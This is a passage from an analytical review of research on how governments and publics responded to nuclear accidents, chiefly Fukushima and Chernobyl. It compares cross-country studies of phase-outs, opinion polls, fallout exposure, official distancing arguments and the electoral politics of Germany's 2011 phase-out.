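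Belgium followed a similar path. Its government planned to soften the country's phase-out law, but a later government largely went back to it. The Nuclear Energy Agency concludes from such cases that countries committed to nuclear power stayed committed, while those with plans to leave it sped them up.

This rule fits eight of the twelve countries in the table. Germany and Belgium returned to their phase-outs, and France, the UK, the US, China, Russia and India kept their reactors and their broad support for nuclear power. Japan, Switzerland, Italy and Taiwan don't fit, because all four had been planning new reactors. The accident had happened in Japan, Italy had already rejected nuclear power after Chernobyl, and Taiwan had a long-running fight over the Lungmen plant.

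Switzerland's response is the hardest to explain by earlier policy. The country got two fifths of its electricity from nuclear power, and a month before the accident, voters in the canton of Bern had narrowly supported a new reactor in an advisory vote. Yet within eleven weeks of the accident, the Swiss cabinet decided against all new reactors.

Chien looked for other patterns by comparing three countries that changed policy (Switzerland, Taiwan and Italy) with three that did not (the US, France and India). Countries with more reactors were less likely to change. The share of electricity they got from nuclear power made no clear difference, since Switzerland relied on it heavily and changed its policy, while India relied on it little and did not. Governments that changed policy were also more likely to be unpopular or facing elections.

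Six countries are too few to establish such a pattern, and adding Japan and Germany weakens it. Japan had almost as many reactors as France, and Germany had nearly as many as India, but both Japan and Germany decided on a phase-out. The comparison is more useful as a source of explanations to test elsewhere.

Fukushima's effect on nuclear power worldwide looks modest. In 2009, the Nuclear Energy Agency and the International Atomic Energy Agency projected between 511 and 782 GW of nuclear capacity in 2035. By 2016 they had reduced this to between 418 and 683 GW, a fall of 18 percent at the low end and 13 percent at the high end. Part of the fall must be due to Fukushima, but the Nuclear Energy Agency gives more weight to cheap natural gas, weak demand for electricity and investors' caution after the financial crisis of 2008. The agency exists to support the use of nuclear energy, so it might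 play down the accident's effect, but the economic problems it describes were real. Construction also began on 33 reactors in the six years after the accident.

### Ninety countries

Political scientists have also combined a purpose-built dataset of 90 countries with detailed case studies of Germany and Japan. They found that "voice and accountability" was negatively correlated with changes in nuclear programmes. Media openness and political stability were positively correlated with decisions about nuclear power, presumably decisions to change course.

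The World Bank's "voice and accountability" indicator measures how far citizens can choose their government and speak, organise and publish freely. Countries with higher scores were less likely to change their nuclear programmes. This is surprising, because one would expect governments that answer to voters to react more strongly to a frightening accident. Countries with more open media, or with less risk of political upheaval, were more likely to act.

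The twelve countries in the table seem to suggest the opposite, but the table omits many relevant countries. All six that turned away from nuclear power were democracies, while China and Russia, which score very low on voice and accountability, kept going. The table leaves out most democracies that did not react, such as Canada and Finland. It also leaves out countries without reactors, which must make up at least 60 of the 90, and some of these changed their plans. Kuwait, which is not a democracy, abandoned its programme, and Thailand postponed its first reactor twice, by three years each time.

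The statistics may also be hard to interpret because voice and media openness overlap so much. If a model includes both, the coefficient for voice compares countries whose media are equally open. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the model is

tendency to change = 2 × media openness − voice.

A country that scores 9 on both measures gets a combined score of 9, and one that scores 2 on both gets 2, so the more democratic country is more likely to change its policy even though voice has a negative sign. Few countries have very open media but little accountability to voters, or the reverse, so a small number of unusual countries could determine that sign.

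Media openness fits the case studies fairly well, because journalists in Germany, Italy and Switzerland could criticise nuclear power freely. Journalists in France, Britain and the United States could too, so openness cannot explain why the two groups of countries acted differently. Political stability fits Germany and Switzerland. Japan, however, changed prime ministers almost every year, and Silvio Berlusconi's government in Italy was close to collapse. Stability fits these two countries only if it means the absence of violence and unrest, as in the World Bank's indicators.

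The signs suggest weak tendencies across many different kinds of country. They do not show that a more accountable government would have kept Germany's reactors open, or explain why two democracies with free media, such as France and Germany, responded differently.

### Four countries and three shocks

*Same events, different trajectories*, by Dei, Locatelli and colleagues, is narrower but deeper. It compares how France, the UK, Germany and Italy responded to three shocks: the oil crises of the 1970s, the Chernobyl accident of 1986 and Fukushima. The researchers analysed 266 documents, sorted their findings under 60 codes, and checked the results in two workshops with nuclear specialists. Because each country appears three times, readers can see whether it always reacts in the same way.

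| Country | Oil crises, 1970s | Chernobyl, 1986 | Fukushima, 2011 |
|---|---|---|---|
| France | Rapid expansion | Kept its reactors | Kept its reactors |
| UK | Comparatively little investment | Kept its reactors | Kept its reactors and its plans for more |
| Germany | Substantial investment | Kept its reactors, but opposition grew | Returned to its phase-out |
| Italy | Little expansion | Closed its reactors after a referendum in 1987 | Rejected a return |

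The researchers explain these outcomes by the conditions before each shock. They borrow the term "momentum" from the historian Thomas Hughes, who used it to describe how a large technical system, such as an electricity grid, tends to keep going in the same direction. Money, trained staff, suppliers, regulators and political supporters come to depend on the system. A strong system can survive an accident that may end a weak one. The researchers list 21 factors that contribute to momentum, including public finance, media support, long-term planning and a solution for radioactive waste.

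The oil crises alone, for example, cannot explain why France expanded nuclear power quickly and Italy did not. Both had a strong reason to look for an alternative to oil, which in 1973 supplied 69 percent of France's energy and 75 percent of Italy's. But France already had research centres, an industrial base and a state-owned electricity company that could build reactors to a standard design with public money. Italy had less of all this and a more divided political system.

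Germany reacted differently at different times. It invested in nuclear power after the oil crises and kept its reactors after Chernobyl, even though that accident was much closer to Germany than Fukushima was. But by 2011 it had a phase-out law, an established Green Party and a press that was mostly critical of nuclear power. A permanent German fear of radiation therefore can't fully explain its response to Fukushima.

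French officials had blamed Chernobyl on Soviet management and technology, and a centralised state protected nuclear policy from its opponents. In Britain, both main parties supported nuclear power. The government had rescued British Energy, which owned most of the country's reactors, after a financial crisis in 2002. According to Dei and colleagues, the rescue cost taxpayers over £10 billion.

The British case also reveals a problem with the theory. Britain's industry was financially weak but survived because it had political support. Germany's lost because it lacked that support, even though it was technically and financially strong. With 21 factors and only four countries, researchers can nearly always find a factor that was strong where nuclear power survived and weak where it did not. If they then infer strong momentum from a system's survival, the explanation is circular.

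The theory would be more convincing if somebody had scored the 21 factors before an accident and predicted the result. A forecast made in February 2011 might well have been wrong. Germany's government had just extended the lives of its reactors, Switzerland was preparing to replace its own, and Japan had one of the most powerful nuclear industries in the world. Japan had adopted its plan for a large nuclear expansion only nine months before the accident (Duffield 2015, *Japanese Energy Policy after Fukushima Daiichi*).

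The study also attributes the phase-outs in Italy and Germany partly to direct democracy, on the grounds that it lets public fear determine policy. This is plausible for Italy, where voters decided the matter in referendums in 1987 and 2011, but it looks doubtful for Germany, which never held a national referendum on nuclear power and whose parliament passed both phase-out laws. The researchers describe themselves as industrial engineers with long experience in the nuclear sector, and they tend to treat the end of nuclear power as a failure to withstand emotion. A critic of the industry could use the same facts to argue that France and Britain ignored legitimate public concern.

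The oil crises, Chernobyl and Fukushima each had different effects in countries of similar size and wealth, and the policies and institutions already in place before each shock account for much of the difference. This main finding does not depend on whether one approves of nuclear power.

### Does the effect fade after seven years?

If an accident changes policy by alarming people, its effect might wear off as they forget. Emam, Grebel and Tudor (2020), in *Do we need disasters to adopt more environmental policies?*, tried to measure how long this takes. They counted the renewable energy policies in force in 34 rich countries each year from 1980 to 2015, and tested whether the number rose after three nuclear accidents: Chernobyl, Fukushima and a smaller accident in 1999 at a fuel plant in Tokaimura, Japan. They concluded that the effect of an accident fades after about seven years.

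The figure comes from a model in which each country has a long-run level of policy activity. A shock pushes the country away from this level, and the country then closes a fixed share of the remaining gap each year. That share is 0.141 in the preferred version, and 1 ÷ 0.141 is about 7.1 years. The two simpler versions have shares of 0.117 and 0.097, which would give about 8.5 and 10 years.

But "fades out" is too strong. If a country closes 14.1 percent of the remaining gap each year, the share of the original shock left after seven years is

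(1 − 0.141)⁷ ≈ 0.35.

About a third of the effect would remain after seven years. Half would be gone after four and a half years, but shrinking to 5 percent would take nearly twenty years. If the share is 0.097, almost half the effect would remain after seven years.

The data also end in 2015, so they can't show whether Fukushima's effect faded after seven years. Emam and colleagues' estimate for Fukushima was 1.200 whether they limited the accident's effect to five, seven or nine years. All three windows cover the same years of data, 2011 to 2015, so the estimates could hardly have differed.

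A more basic problem is that all the countries experienced each accident at the same time, so the model cannot easily separate an accident's effect from anything else that happened in the same years. Renewable energy policies were becoming more common anyway as wind and solar power got cheaper and concern about climate change grew. The results for individual accidents suggest that this matters: Tokaimura, which rates 4 on the seven-point international scale of nuclear accidents, has a consistently large effect in the models, while Chernobyl, which rates 7, has no robust effect.

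Emam and colleagues suggest that renewable technology was too immature in 1986 to benefit from Chernobyl. If so, governments might have funded more research instead, but the study found no robust increase in research policies either. A simpler explanation is that Tokaimura came just before a general boom in renewable energy policy. The researchers say they found a correlation and do not claim to have shown its cause.

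The seven-year figure is a rough estimate of how quickly one kind of policymaking returns to normal. We could not use even a reliable estimate to work out how long a nuclear phase-out lasts, because many countries adopted subsidies for solar panels without closing a reactor, and a law to close reactors stays in force until a parliament repeals it. We need to look at the phase-outs themselves to find out whether they lasted.

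### What became of the decisions to leave

Here are the main later steps in the six countries that turned away from nuclear power, up to the beginning of 2026.

| Country | Later decisions | Main reasons given |
|---|---|---|
| Japan | April 2014: new plan abandons the phase-out. February 2025: government drops its aim of relying on nuclear power as little as possible. January 2026: the owner of Fukushima Daiichi restarts a reactor at another plant | Energy security, cost, emissions, rising demand |
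| Germany | Last three reactors close in April 2023, three and a half months late | The delay was a response to the loss of Russian gas |
| Switzerland | May 2017: voters approve a ban on new reactors. August 2025: government proposes to lift it | Security of supply, climate targets |
| Italy | Early 2025: government adopts a bill to allow new types of reactor | Energy security, emissions |
| Belgium | March 2022: government decides to run two reactors for ten more years. May 2025: parliament repeals the phase-out | Energy security after Russia's invasion of Ukraine |
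| Taiwan | May 2025: last reactor closes. August 2025: most voters in a referendum favour restarting it, but too few take part for the result to count | Supporters of a restart cited energy security and demand |

By 2025, only Germany and Taiwan had fully carried out their decisions against nuclear power. Japan and Belgium had reversed theirs, and the governments of Switzerland and Italy had proposed doing the same. A researcher comparing the six countries in 2013 would have put them in one group.

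These dates do not suggest a common seven-year limit. Japan's cabinet decision lasted nineteen months, until a different party had won power and written a new energy plan. The Belgian phase-out lasted more than ten years, though another government weakened it in 2015 by letting two old reactors run longer. Swiss voters confirmed the ban on new reactors six years after the accident, when the accident's effect should have mostly faded under the usual reading of the seven-year figure.

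Most of the reversals came after Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022 and gas prices soared. This new shock made dependence on imported fuel look more dangerous at a time when many governments also wanted to cut emissions. Memories of Fukushima had probably faded too, which would have made it easier to change course. The two explanations are hard to separate, but if fading memories had been enough, more of the reversals would probably have come before 2022.

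Russia's invasion of Ukraine also affected countries differently. Belgium kept two fairly modern reactors running. Germany's government kept its three remaining reactors open through one winter but did not order new fuel. Dei and colleagues report that by 2024–2025 most Germans in opinion polls favoured a return to nuclear power, but by then all the country's reactors had closed and their owners were dismantling them.

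This suggests that a policy lasts longer if it destroys what a later government would need to reverse it. Japan's utilities kept most of their reactors able to restart, so a new government could change course without building anything. If Germany repealed its ban, it would still have to wait many years for a reactor. Italy is in much the same position because it closed its plants after Chernobyl and would have to rebuild its nuclear industry almost from nothing.

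Some countries that seemed unaffected in 2013 also changed their policies later. In 2015, France passed a law that capped its nuclear capacity and set a target of cutting nuclear power's share of electricity to half by 2025. The Nuclear Energy Agency thought such delayed decisions, in France and also in Sweden, might affect capacity in 2035 more than the immediate reactions had. It did not think the French law was necessarily a direct result of Fukushima, but it thought growing concern about safety had influenced the timing of the debate. France later postponed the target to 2035, then dropped it in 2023.

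South Korea's government reaffirmed its nuclear plans after checking its reactors in 2011. Then investigators found that suppliers had forged safety documents, and operators had to close several reactors temporarily. A new energy plan in January 2014 reduced the target for nuclear power from about 40 percent of generating capacity to 29 percent. In 2017 a new president, Moon Jae-in, announced a gradual phase-out and cited Fukushima as one reason. His successor, Yoon Suk-yeol, cancelled the phase-out in 2022. A comparison of countries that stopped in 2013 would therefore have shown no change of direction in South Korea.

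## Do countries react more to disasters that are close to them?

By Birkland's definition, a focusing event can harm a community of interest as well as a place. Members of such a community can live anywhere, so a disaster abroad can concern them too. The Fukushima Daiichi disaster forced people from their homes in one part of Japan, but anyone who lives beside a reactor has some reason to worry when another one melts down.

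A country can be close to a disaster in at least three ways. It can be physically near. The harm can reach its people, as when the wind carries fallout over a border. Or its technology and society can resemble those of the country where the disaster happened, so that it might have a similar disaster. A country can be close in one way but not in another. South Korea is only about 1,200 kilometres from Fukushima, but the wind blew most of the radiation out over the Pacific. The United States is across the Pacific from Fukushima, but 23 of its reactors had the same type of General Electric containment as the ones that melted down.

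### Distance from Fukushima

A country's distance from the Fukushima plant does not explain well how its government responded to the accident. Germany, almost 9,000 kilometres away, closed reactors, while China and South Korea, which are much closer, kept building them.

Public opinion is a fairer test, since a nearby accident could frighten people without changing their government's policy. Much of the research uses a poll that WIN-Gallup International, a network of polling firms, ran in 47 countries between 21 March and 10 April 2011. Interviewers asked people whether they favoured nuclear power and whether they had favoured it before the earthquake. Two research teams got opposite results from these answers.

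Kim, Kim and Kim (2013), in *Effect of the Fukushima nuclear disaster on global public acceptance*, used 24,556 poll responses from 42 countries and found that support for nuclear power fell more in countries farther from Fukushima. One suggested reason is that people far away had less accurate information and so imagined something worse. Latré, Perko and Thijssen (2017), in *Public opinion change after the Fukushima nuclear accident*, reanalysed the poll using 23,331 people in 41 countries, excluding Japan, and a model that accounts for similar answers within a country. Support fell from 51 to 46.5 percent overall, but by 14 points in China, 15 in Bangladesh and 12 in South Korea, so they concluded that nearer countries reacted more.

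This second result is more plausible, but the effect of distance was no longer significant when Latré and colleagues removed China, Hong Kong, South Korea and Vietnam from the analysis. The largest fall in their sample, 19 points, was in Iraq, more than 8,000 kilometres from the plant. Japan's neighbours may have reacted unusually strongly even if reactions do not generally weaken with distance.

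Even Japan's neighbours may have reacted for reasons other than distance. Before the Fukushima accident, 84 percent of Chinese and 87 percent of South Korean respondents favoured nuclear power, so support had further to fall. Some Asian countries also face earthquakes and tsunamis. Ipsos' *Sharp World Wide Drop in Support for Nuclear Energy* reported that 26 percent of new opponents worldwide said the accident had caused their opposition, compared with more than half in Japan, China, South Korea and India. India is far from Fukushima, but it was also expanding its nuclear programme.

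Both analyses of the WIN-Gallup poll rely on people's memories of their earlier opinions. Interviewers asked about those opinions only after reminding people of the tsunami and the accident, which probably led respondents to exaggerate how much their views had changed. *The Fukushima accident and public perceptions about nuclear power around the globe* (Bauer, Gylstorff and colleagues, 2018) avoided this problem by comparing polls taken before and after the accident in 28 countries other than Japan. Distance had no significant effect (*p* = 0.137). The paper describes the direction of the estimate in two contradictory ways, so the estimate offers little support to either side. Adding Japan to the data made the effect significant.

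Being at the site of a disaster clearly matters. According to RED C, the Irish firm in the polling network, Japanese net support for nuclear power (the share in favour minus the share against) fell from 34 points to −7, the sharpest fall in the poll. But distant countries also differed widely. GlobeScan's *Opposition to Nuclear Energy Grows* (2011), a poll of 23,231 people in 23 countries that summer, found the biggest impact in Germany and little in Britain, which is about as far from Japan.

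### Fallout from Chernobyl

Very little of Fukushima's fallout reached other countries, so the Chernobyl accident of April 1986 is a better test of whether exposure affects how countries react. Its radioactive cloud drifted across most of Europe, and rain brought the material down unevenly.

In *The Political Construction of the Nuclear Energy Issue* (1995), Koopmans and Duyvendak used the Chernobyl accident to test the common explanation that people protest when something harms them. They counted anti-nuclear protests in West Germany, Switzerland, France and the Netherlands from 1975 to 1989, using one national newspaper per country. They always used the highest attendance estimate printed, usually the organisers', so that any exaggeration would be similar everywhere. They found that protest surged in West Germany after the accident but hardly changed in France or the Netherlands, and concluded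 that political circumstances mattered more than fallout.

Hohenemser and Renn (1988) had used opinion polls to reach a very different conclusion in *Shifting Public Perceptions of Nuclear Risk*. In a group of mostly West European countries, they found a correlation of 0.82 between the average radiation dose and the immediate rise in opposition to nuclear power. A year later the correlation was still 0.79. They thought the public had reacted fairly rationally, in rough proportion to the danger.

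This table shows their dose figures beside Koopmans and Duyvendak's findings on protest. The doses are estimates, in millisieverts (mSv), of what an average person would receive over fifty years. People receive two or three mSv from natural sources every year.

| Country | Average dose from Chernobyl | Number of protests | Number of protesters |
|---|---|---|---|
| West Germany | 0.95 mSv | Very large rise | Largest rise |
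| Switzerland | 0.72 mSv | Small rise | Substantial rise |
| Netherlands | 0.23 mSv | No change | No change |
| France | 0.22 mSv | Small rise | No significant rise |

The two countries with the higher doses also had the larger rises in participation, so the evidence does not rule out exposure as a cause. Koopmans and Duyvendak knew that national averages differed, but argued that nobody could have known the averages in the first weeks. Local radiation levels varied widely, reaching up to 400 times the normal level in parts of France. Koopmans and Duyvendak concluded that the four countries were about equally affected at first, but this does not follow, because the doses could differ even if people were uncertain about them.

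Their political explanation is still needed, because exposure alone does not explain why West Germany's response differed so much from Switzerland's. West Germany's average dose was only about a third higher than Switzerland's. Within West Germany, southern Bavaria received more than twenty times as much radioactive caesium per square metre as the area around Hamburg, yet mass demonstrations also took place at Brokdorf, a reactor site in the lightly affected north.

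Germany's anti-nuclear movement was already active when the cloud from Chernobyl arrived. Less than a month earlier, 80,000 people had demonstrated against a nuclear fuel reprocessing plant at Wackersdorf in Bavaria. The opposition Social Democrats soon called for a phase-out, and some politicians in the governing parties expressed doubts. In the Netherlands, the movement had declined after failing to close the country's two reactors in 1981. A dispute over sites for new reactors was its best chance of a revival, but the Dutch government, facing an election, quickly postponed the decision. The Swiss movement could protest against a controversial project at Kaiseraugst until the government postponed that too. In France, all the major parties supported nuclear power.

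Authorities also influenced how exposed people felt. After Chernobyl, officials in Kehl, on the German bank of the Rhine, told children to keep off the grass, and farmers left lettuces in the ground, while French officials across the bridge in Strasbourg declared similar lettuces harmless. The federal government in Bonn was nearly as reassuring as the one in Paris, but it could not stop German states and towns from closing playgrounds and banning the sale of vegetables. Clean Energy Wire's interview *Nuclear power wouldn't have stood chance even without Chernobyl* gives these regional differences as a reason for the wide debate in Germany. The French debate began partly because people in France could see what was happening in Germany.

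Government decisions could change people's exposure to radiation. Radioactive iodine in milk peaked at about 100 becquerels per litre on the German side of Lake Constance, where farmers kept dairy cattle off the pastures, and at about 1,000 on the Swiss side, where the cattle went on grazing. If protest depended only on exposure, the Swiss who drank this milk should have protested more than their German neighbours, but no one seems to have compared protest around the lake.

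Government precautions may also have spread alarm, which makes the correlation between dose and opposition hard to interpret. Hohenemser and Renn found that opposition rose more where governments had done more to reduce people's doses. They could not tell whether the fallout led to both the precautions and the opposition, whether public anger forced governments to act, or whether the precautions frightened people.

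The two studies also measure different things, opinion in one and protest in the other. People can tell a pollster that they now oppose nuclear power with little effort, so their answers may follow their fear fairly closely. Protest may follow it less closely, because a demonstration also needs organisers, a target and some hope of success.

### How officials placed Fukushima at a distance

A simple measure of a country's similarity to Japan is whether it has nuclear reactors. Latré and colleagues found that support for nuclear power fell about as much after Fukushima in countries without reactors as in countries with them. Support fell more in countries that were building new reactors, but only because of China and Russia.

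This measure may be too crude, since people can disagree about whether two countries' reactors are alike. Hoffman and Durlak (2016), in *The Shelf Life of a Socio-Technical Disaster*, studied how people in the United States, France and Germany argued about this. They coded the causes that officials gave for the accident in safety reports and other documents, and used news coverage for political context.

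They borrowed the term "shelf life" from food, which keeps for longer or shorter depending on what it is, how far it travels and how people handle it. They use it to describe how a disaster stays relevant to politics in another time and place. Opponents of a technology can extend a disaster's shelf life by connecting it with conditions at home. Officials can shorten it through symbolic distancing, which means arguing that the disaster holds no lesson for their country because the place, the technology or the operator is different. The term covers both how far a disaster's influence spreads and how long it lasts, but the three case studies are mainly about how far it spreads.

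In the United States, a task force of the nuclear regulator concluded in July 2011 that a similar sequence of events was unlikely there and that reactors could safely keep running. Hoffman and Durlak found this kind of argument more often than any other in the American documents. Officials described the extraordinary earthquake and tsunami in great technical detail but said much less about the organisations that had failed to prepare. Yet the task force also found that American plants shared some of the weaknesses that had made the Japanese accident worse. Many lacked clear plans for severe accidents, relied on outdated data or could not reliably monitor their spent fuel pools.

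French officials also blamed "extreme natural hazards" beyond what the Japanese plant's designers had planned for. They ordered a "hardened safety core", meaning extra protection for the systems that must work when all others fail. The institute that advised the French regulator admitted that its methods could not show with enough confidence how well each plant would withstand an earthquake. Its experts treated this uncertainty as a reason to strengthen the plants and did not question whether France should have them.

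Angela Merkel began in the same way. Immediately after the earthquake, the chancellor said "We know how safe our plants are" and noted that Germany did not face such earthquakes or waves. Within days, Merkel was arguing that if a highly developed country with high safety standards could not prevent such an accident, that had consequences for Germany too. Germany's natural hazards had not changed, but Merkel was now comparing the two countries' competence instead of their exposure to those hazards.

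Hoffman and Durlak argue that distancing failed in Germany partly because the country had a growing renewable energy industry that wanted to replace nuclear power. Renewables' share of German electricity had risen from 10 percent in 2005 to 20 percent in 2011, which made a phase-out look practical.

Second, campaigners used Germany's affinity with Japan. The day after the earthquake, leaders of the Green Party said that nuclear power was uncontrollable "even in a high-tech country like Japan". That same day, about 60,000 people at a protest planned before the accident formed a 27-mile human chain in Baden-Württemberg, which was to hold a state election two weeks later. German newspapers then helped to maintain the link between the accident and Germany. Kepplinger and Lemke, cited by Hoffman and Durlak, counted 211 German articles about German reactors in the weeks around the accident, against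 50 French articles about French ones.

Third, the government appointed an Ethics Commission, which asked whether Germany should use nuclear power at all. Its members argued that the accident had shown people that the risks were real, although the risks themselves had not changed. Japan's experts had based their safety assessments on assumptions about earthquakes and waves that turned out to be wrong. At the end of May, the commission recommended phasing out nuclear power.

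The Ethics Commission cannot explain the first German shutdowns, because Merkel announced them in mid-March, before the commission existed. It may have made the permanent phase-out easier to defend. Critics said the government set it up for that purpose, and Hoffman and Durlak think there is probably some truth in this.

Germany's affinity with Japan is the weakest of the three. Hoffman and Durlak trace it to German advisers in nineteenth-century Japan and to the two countries' recovery after 1945, but they offer little evidence that this history influenced German voters. The Greens instead argued that Japan was technologically advanced, and French or American campaigners could have made the same argument. If only technical similarity mattered, Americans should have felt closest to the accident.

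After the Fukushima accident, German engineers reached much the same conclusion as American and French ones. Germany's Reactor Safety Commission judged German plants to be safer than Japan's and recommended no major change of policy. Differences in safety assessments therefore cannot explain why the three countries' policies differed. In Germany, opponents of nuclear power had enough influence to get the government to consult people other than engineers.

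### When is "it couldn't happen here" a sound argument?

Written out in full, the distancing argument goes like this:

1. The disaster happened because of a particular feature of the place, such as the reactor's design, its regulator or a local hazard.
2. Our reactors do not share that feature.
3. Nothing else is likely to cause a similar disaster here.
4. So the disaster gives us no reason to change our policy.

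People usually defend the first two steps and leave out the third.

A difference in design can be a very good reason for distancing. Chernobyl's reactor had a graphite core and serious design flaws that Western reactors did not share, so a Western engineer could fairly say that the same explosion would not happen at home. But some other kind of accident might still produce equally bad fallout. Hohenemser and Renn found that Chernobyl's release was broadly similar to what American physicists had estimated in 1975 for the worst accident in a Western water-cooled reactor, though the comparison does not show how likely that accident was. After Fukushima, American officials could not rely much on differences in design, since many of their reactors closely resembled the Japanese ones.

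A country's claim that its nuclear regulator is better than Japan's is harder to check, partly because the regulator often makes the claim itself. Fukushima Daiichi was protected against a tsunami of 5.7 metres, but the waves reached about 15 metres. Experts had warned of much larger waves for over a decade. A foreign regulator could show that it was different by citing similar warnings it had acted on. But the chairman of the US regulator told Congress that most plants' protection against outside hazards dated from the 1960s and 1970s, and that few plants' protection had been reviewed since.

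Critics of the Japanese authorities can strengthen this kind of distancing without meaning to. The discussion paper *In the Shadow of Tomioka* argues that even many very critical accounts of Fukushima separate it from the rest of the nuclear industry. For example, blaming the accident on a Japanese regulator that was too close to the industry may leave readers thinking that reactors are safe wherever the regulator is independent.

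A difference in hazard may matter less than it seems, even when it is easy to establish. A tsunami cannot reach Bavaria, but the Japanese reactors melted down because they lost the power they needed for cooling, and a river flood, a fire or an attack could also cut off a plant's power.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a reactor on the Japanese coast has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of losing all cooling, and that tsunamis account for nine tenths of this risk. A similar reactor inland would have a 1 in 10,000 chance. Its owner could truthfully say that it was ten times safer. But if a country ran 17 such reactors for thirty years, the chance of at least one failure would be

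1 − (1 − 0.0001)⁵¹⁰ ≈ 5 percent.

Whether that is acceptable depends on how bad an accident would be and what the alternatives are. The absence of tsunamis cannot settle it.

Distancing becomes an evasion when people describe the disaster so narrowly that it could never happen again. The exact sequence of events at Fukushima was unlikely to occur in the United States, but it was also unlikely to recur in Japan. A better description would include what would have prevented the harm, such as backup generators that a flood could not reach. The American regulator required such changes even while its officials played down the accident's relevance.

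It is also a bad sign if people use foreign experience only when it suits them. If a government counts decades of safe operation in Japan as evidence that its own reactors are safe, it cannot consistently dismiss a Japanese accident as irrelevant.

Opponents of nuclear power can conclude too much from one accident. An accident can show that experts' assumptions may be wrong, but it cannot show that every reactor is dangerous enough to give up. In April 2011, Ipsos (2011) asked people in 24 countries whether Fukushima showed that all nuclear facilities were vulnerable to deadly unforeseen events, and that the world should therefore stop planning new ones. Of those who had heard of the accident, 69 percent agreed. Because the question combined a claim about risk with a policy, we can't tell how many people accepted only the claim about risk.

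### What proximity leaves to politics

Italy and West Germany received almost the same average radiation dose from Chernobyl, 0.91 and 0.95 millisieverts, yet only Italy closed its reactors. Exposure may have made both publics more hostile to nuclear power, but something else must account for the difference in policy. After Fukushima, public support for nuclear power fell sharply in China and South Korea, but neither government gave it up.

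Proximity may affect policy more within a country than between countries. O'Donovan's work on American states suggests that nearby disasters can contribute to policy change, but those states share a federal government and much of their news.

A country's past reactions may predict how its public opinion responds to a disaster better than its location does. Across 11 countries, Bauer and colleagues found a correlation of 0.84 between how far acceptance of nuclear power fell after Chernobyl and how far it fell after Fukushima. They attribute this to cultural memory, the shared images and stories people use to make sense of a new accident. With so few countries, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.5 to 0.95, and Italy, which had the largest fall both times, may account for much of the observed correlation.

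Policy can also affect how threatening people find a technology. Koopmans and Duyvendak compared polls from 1978 and 1987, subtracting the share of people who thought nuclear power worthwhile from the share who found its risks unacceptable. Between the two polls, the difference fell from 2 points to −3 in France but rose from −3 to 49 in Denmark, although Denmark had received slightly less fallout per person.

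In the meantime, France had built its reactors and Denmark had dropped its plans for any. Koopmans and Duyvendak argue that people who see no chance of stopping a technology tend to stop seeing it as a problem, while opposition grows when it succeeds. Two polls nine years apart cannot show whether policy or opinion changed first, and Danish politicians may have been following a public that had already changed its mind. But the French and the Danes had similar opinions at the start, so neither those opinions nor the fallout can explain why their views later differed so much.

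## How do elections, institutions and organised groups shape the response?

An accident can frighten people in two countries equally and still change the law in only one of them. For the law to change, politicians have to expect that ignoring the fear would hurt them politically, and everyone with the power to block a new law has to let it pass. Fukushima is useful for studying this because governments with very different elections, parties and constitutions had to respond to the same accident.

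### Six European countries

Chien (2014), in *Crisis and Essence of Choice*, compared Germany, France, Spain, Sweden, Italy and Switzerland after Fukushima and explained their policies by elections, past experience and institutional setting. The study combines punctuated equilibrium theory with positive political theory, which treats politicians as people who pursue their own goals, such as re-election, under a given set of rules. In Chien's account, these three factors affect how much attention policymakers give to an accident, and therefore what they do about it.

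The table below applies the variables to each country's public record. The entries are not Chien's own scores.

| Country | Elections after March 2011 | Past experience | Institutional setting | Response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Germany | Six state elections by September 2011, three of them in March | Chernobyl fallout; phase-out law of 2002 | Federal state; proportional voting; Greens in parliament | Phase-out |
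| Switzerland | Cantonal elections from March; federal election in October 2011 | Chernobyl fallout; ten-year ban on new reactors from 1990 | Five parties in cabinet; voters can call referendums on laws and new reactors | Phase-out |
| Italy | Local elections in May 2011 | Chernobyl fallout; referendum of 1987 | Voters can repeal laws by referendum | Rejected a return |
| France | Local elections in March 2011; presidential election in spring 2012 | Rapid expansion from 1974, continued after Chernobyl | Centralised state; strong president; few Greens in parliament | Safety upgrades; later a target for reducing nuclear power |
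| Spain | Regional elections in May, general election in November 2011 | Halt to new reactors since 1984 | Two dominant parties | Kept its reactors |
| Sweden | No national election until 2014 | Heavy Chernobyl fallout; phase-out plan of 1980, later abandoned | Proportional voting; Greens in parliament | Kept its reactors and the option of replacing them |

Elections explain part of the difference between countries. Germany and Switzerland held elections soon after the Fukushima accident and decided to phase out nuclear power, while Sweden had no national election and kept its policy. But Spain elected a new parliament eight months after the accident and changed its policy little. Spain had stopped approving reactors in the 1980s, so its politicians had no expansion to cancel.

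Past experience alone is a worse predictor. Chien's 2013 study, which covered a partly different group of countries, found that earlier nuclear accidents did not reliably predict what a country would do. According to figures reproduced in the study, Chernobyl left moderate caesium contamination across 12,000 square kilometres of Sweden, against 1,300 of Switzerland and 300 of Italy, yet Sweden was the one that carried on with nuclear power. Institutions don't fully explain the differences either, since Sweden and Germany responded differently although both had proportional voting and a Green Party in parliament.

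A combination of the three might still explain the responses, but six countries are too few to test this. Three yes-or-no variables have 2³ = 8 possible combinations, so each country could have a different one, and any set of responses would then fit.

The choice of which elections to count also matters. Chien's 2013 study recorded "no election" for France and India but counted cantonal elections in Switzerland. France also held cantonal elections, on 20 and 27 March 2011, and several Indian states voted that April and May. A country that elects its parliament every four years has roughly a one in four chance of a national election in the year after an accident. If local elections count as well, almost every democracy has an election in that year. There may be good reasons to count some local elections and not others, but a researcher needs to choose the rule before looking at the responses.

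### Germany from March to August 2011

When the tsunami struck Japan, Germany's anti-nuclear groups were already campaigning. Angela Merkel's government had extended reactor lifetimes the previous autumn, and Hoffman and Durlak describe a wave of protest in the months that followed. The protesters wanted the 2002 phase-out law back, so they did not have to invent a policy or persuade anyone that it was workable. Several states governed by the opposition had also challenged the extension in the constitutional court.

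On 14 March, three days after the earthquake, Merkel suspended the extension for three months. The next day, she and the premiers of the states with reactors agreed to shut the seven oldest during that time. An eighth, at Krümmel, was already out of service with technical faults, so the law passed that summer closed eight. The moratorium did not need a vote in parliament because German states supervise the reactors on their territory and could order the shutdowns themselves. This was fast but legally weak, and courts later ruled that the state of Hesse had acted unlawfully when it closed the two reactors at Biblis.

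The state elections came next. Merkel's Christian Democrats had governed Baden-Württemberg since 1953. The state's premier, Stefan Mappus, was a prominent supporter of the extension, and it had just bought 45 percent of the company that ran its reactors. On 27 March the Greens' share of the vote rose from 11.7 to 24.2 percent, and they formed a government with the Social Democrats under the first Green premier of any German state. In Rhineland-Palatinate, which voted the same day, the Greens went from 4.6 to 15.4 percent.

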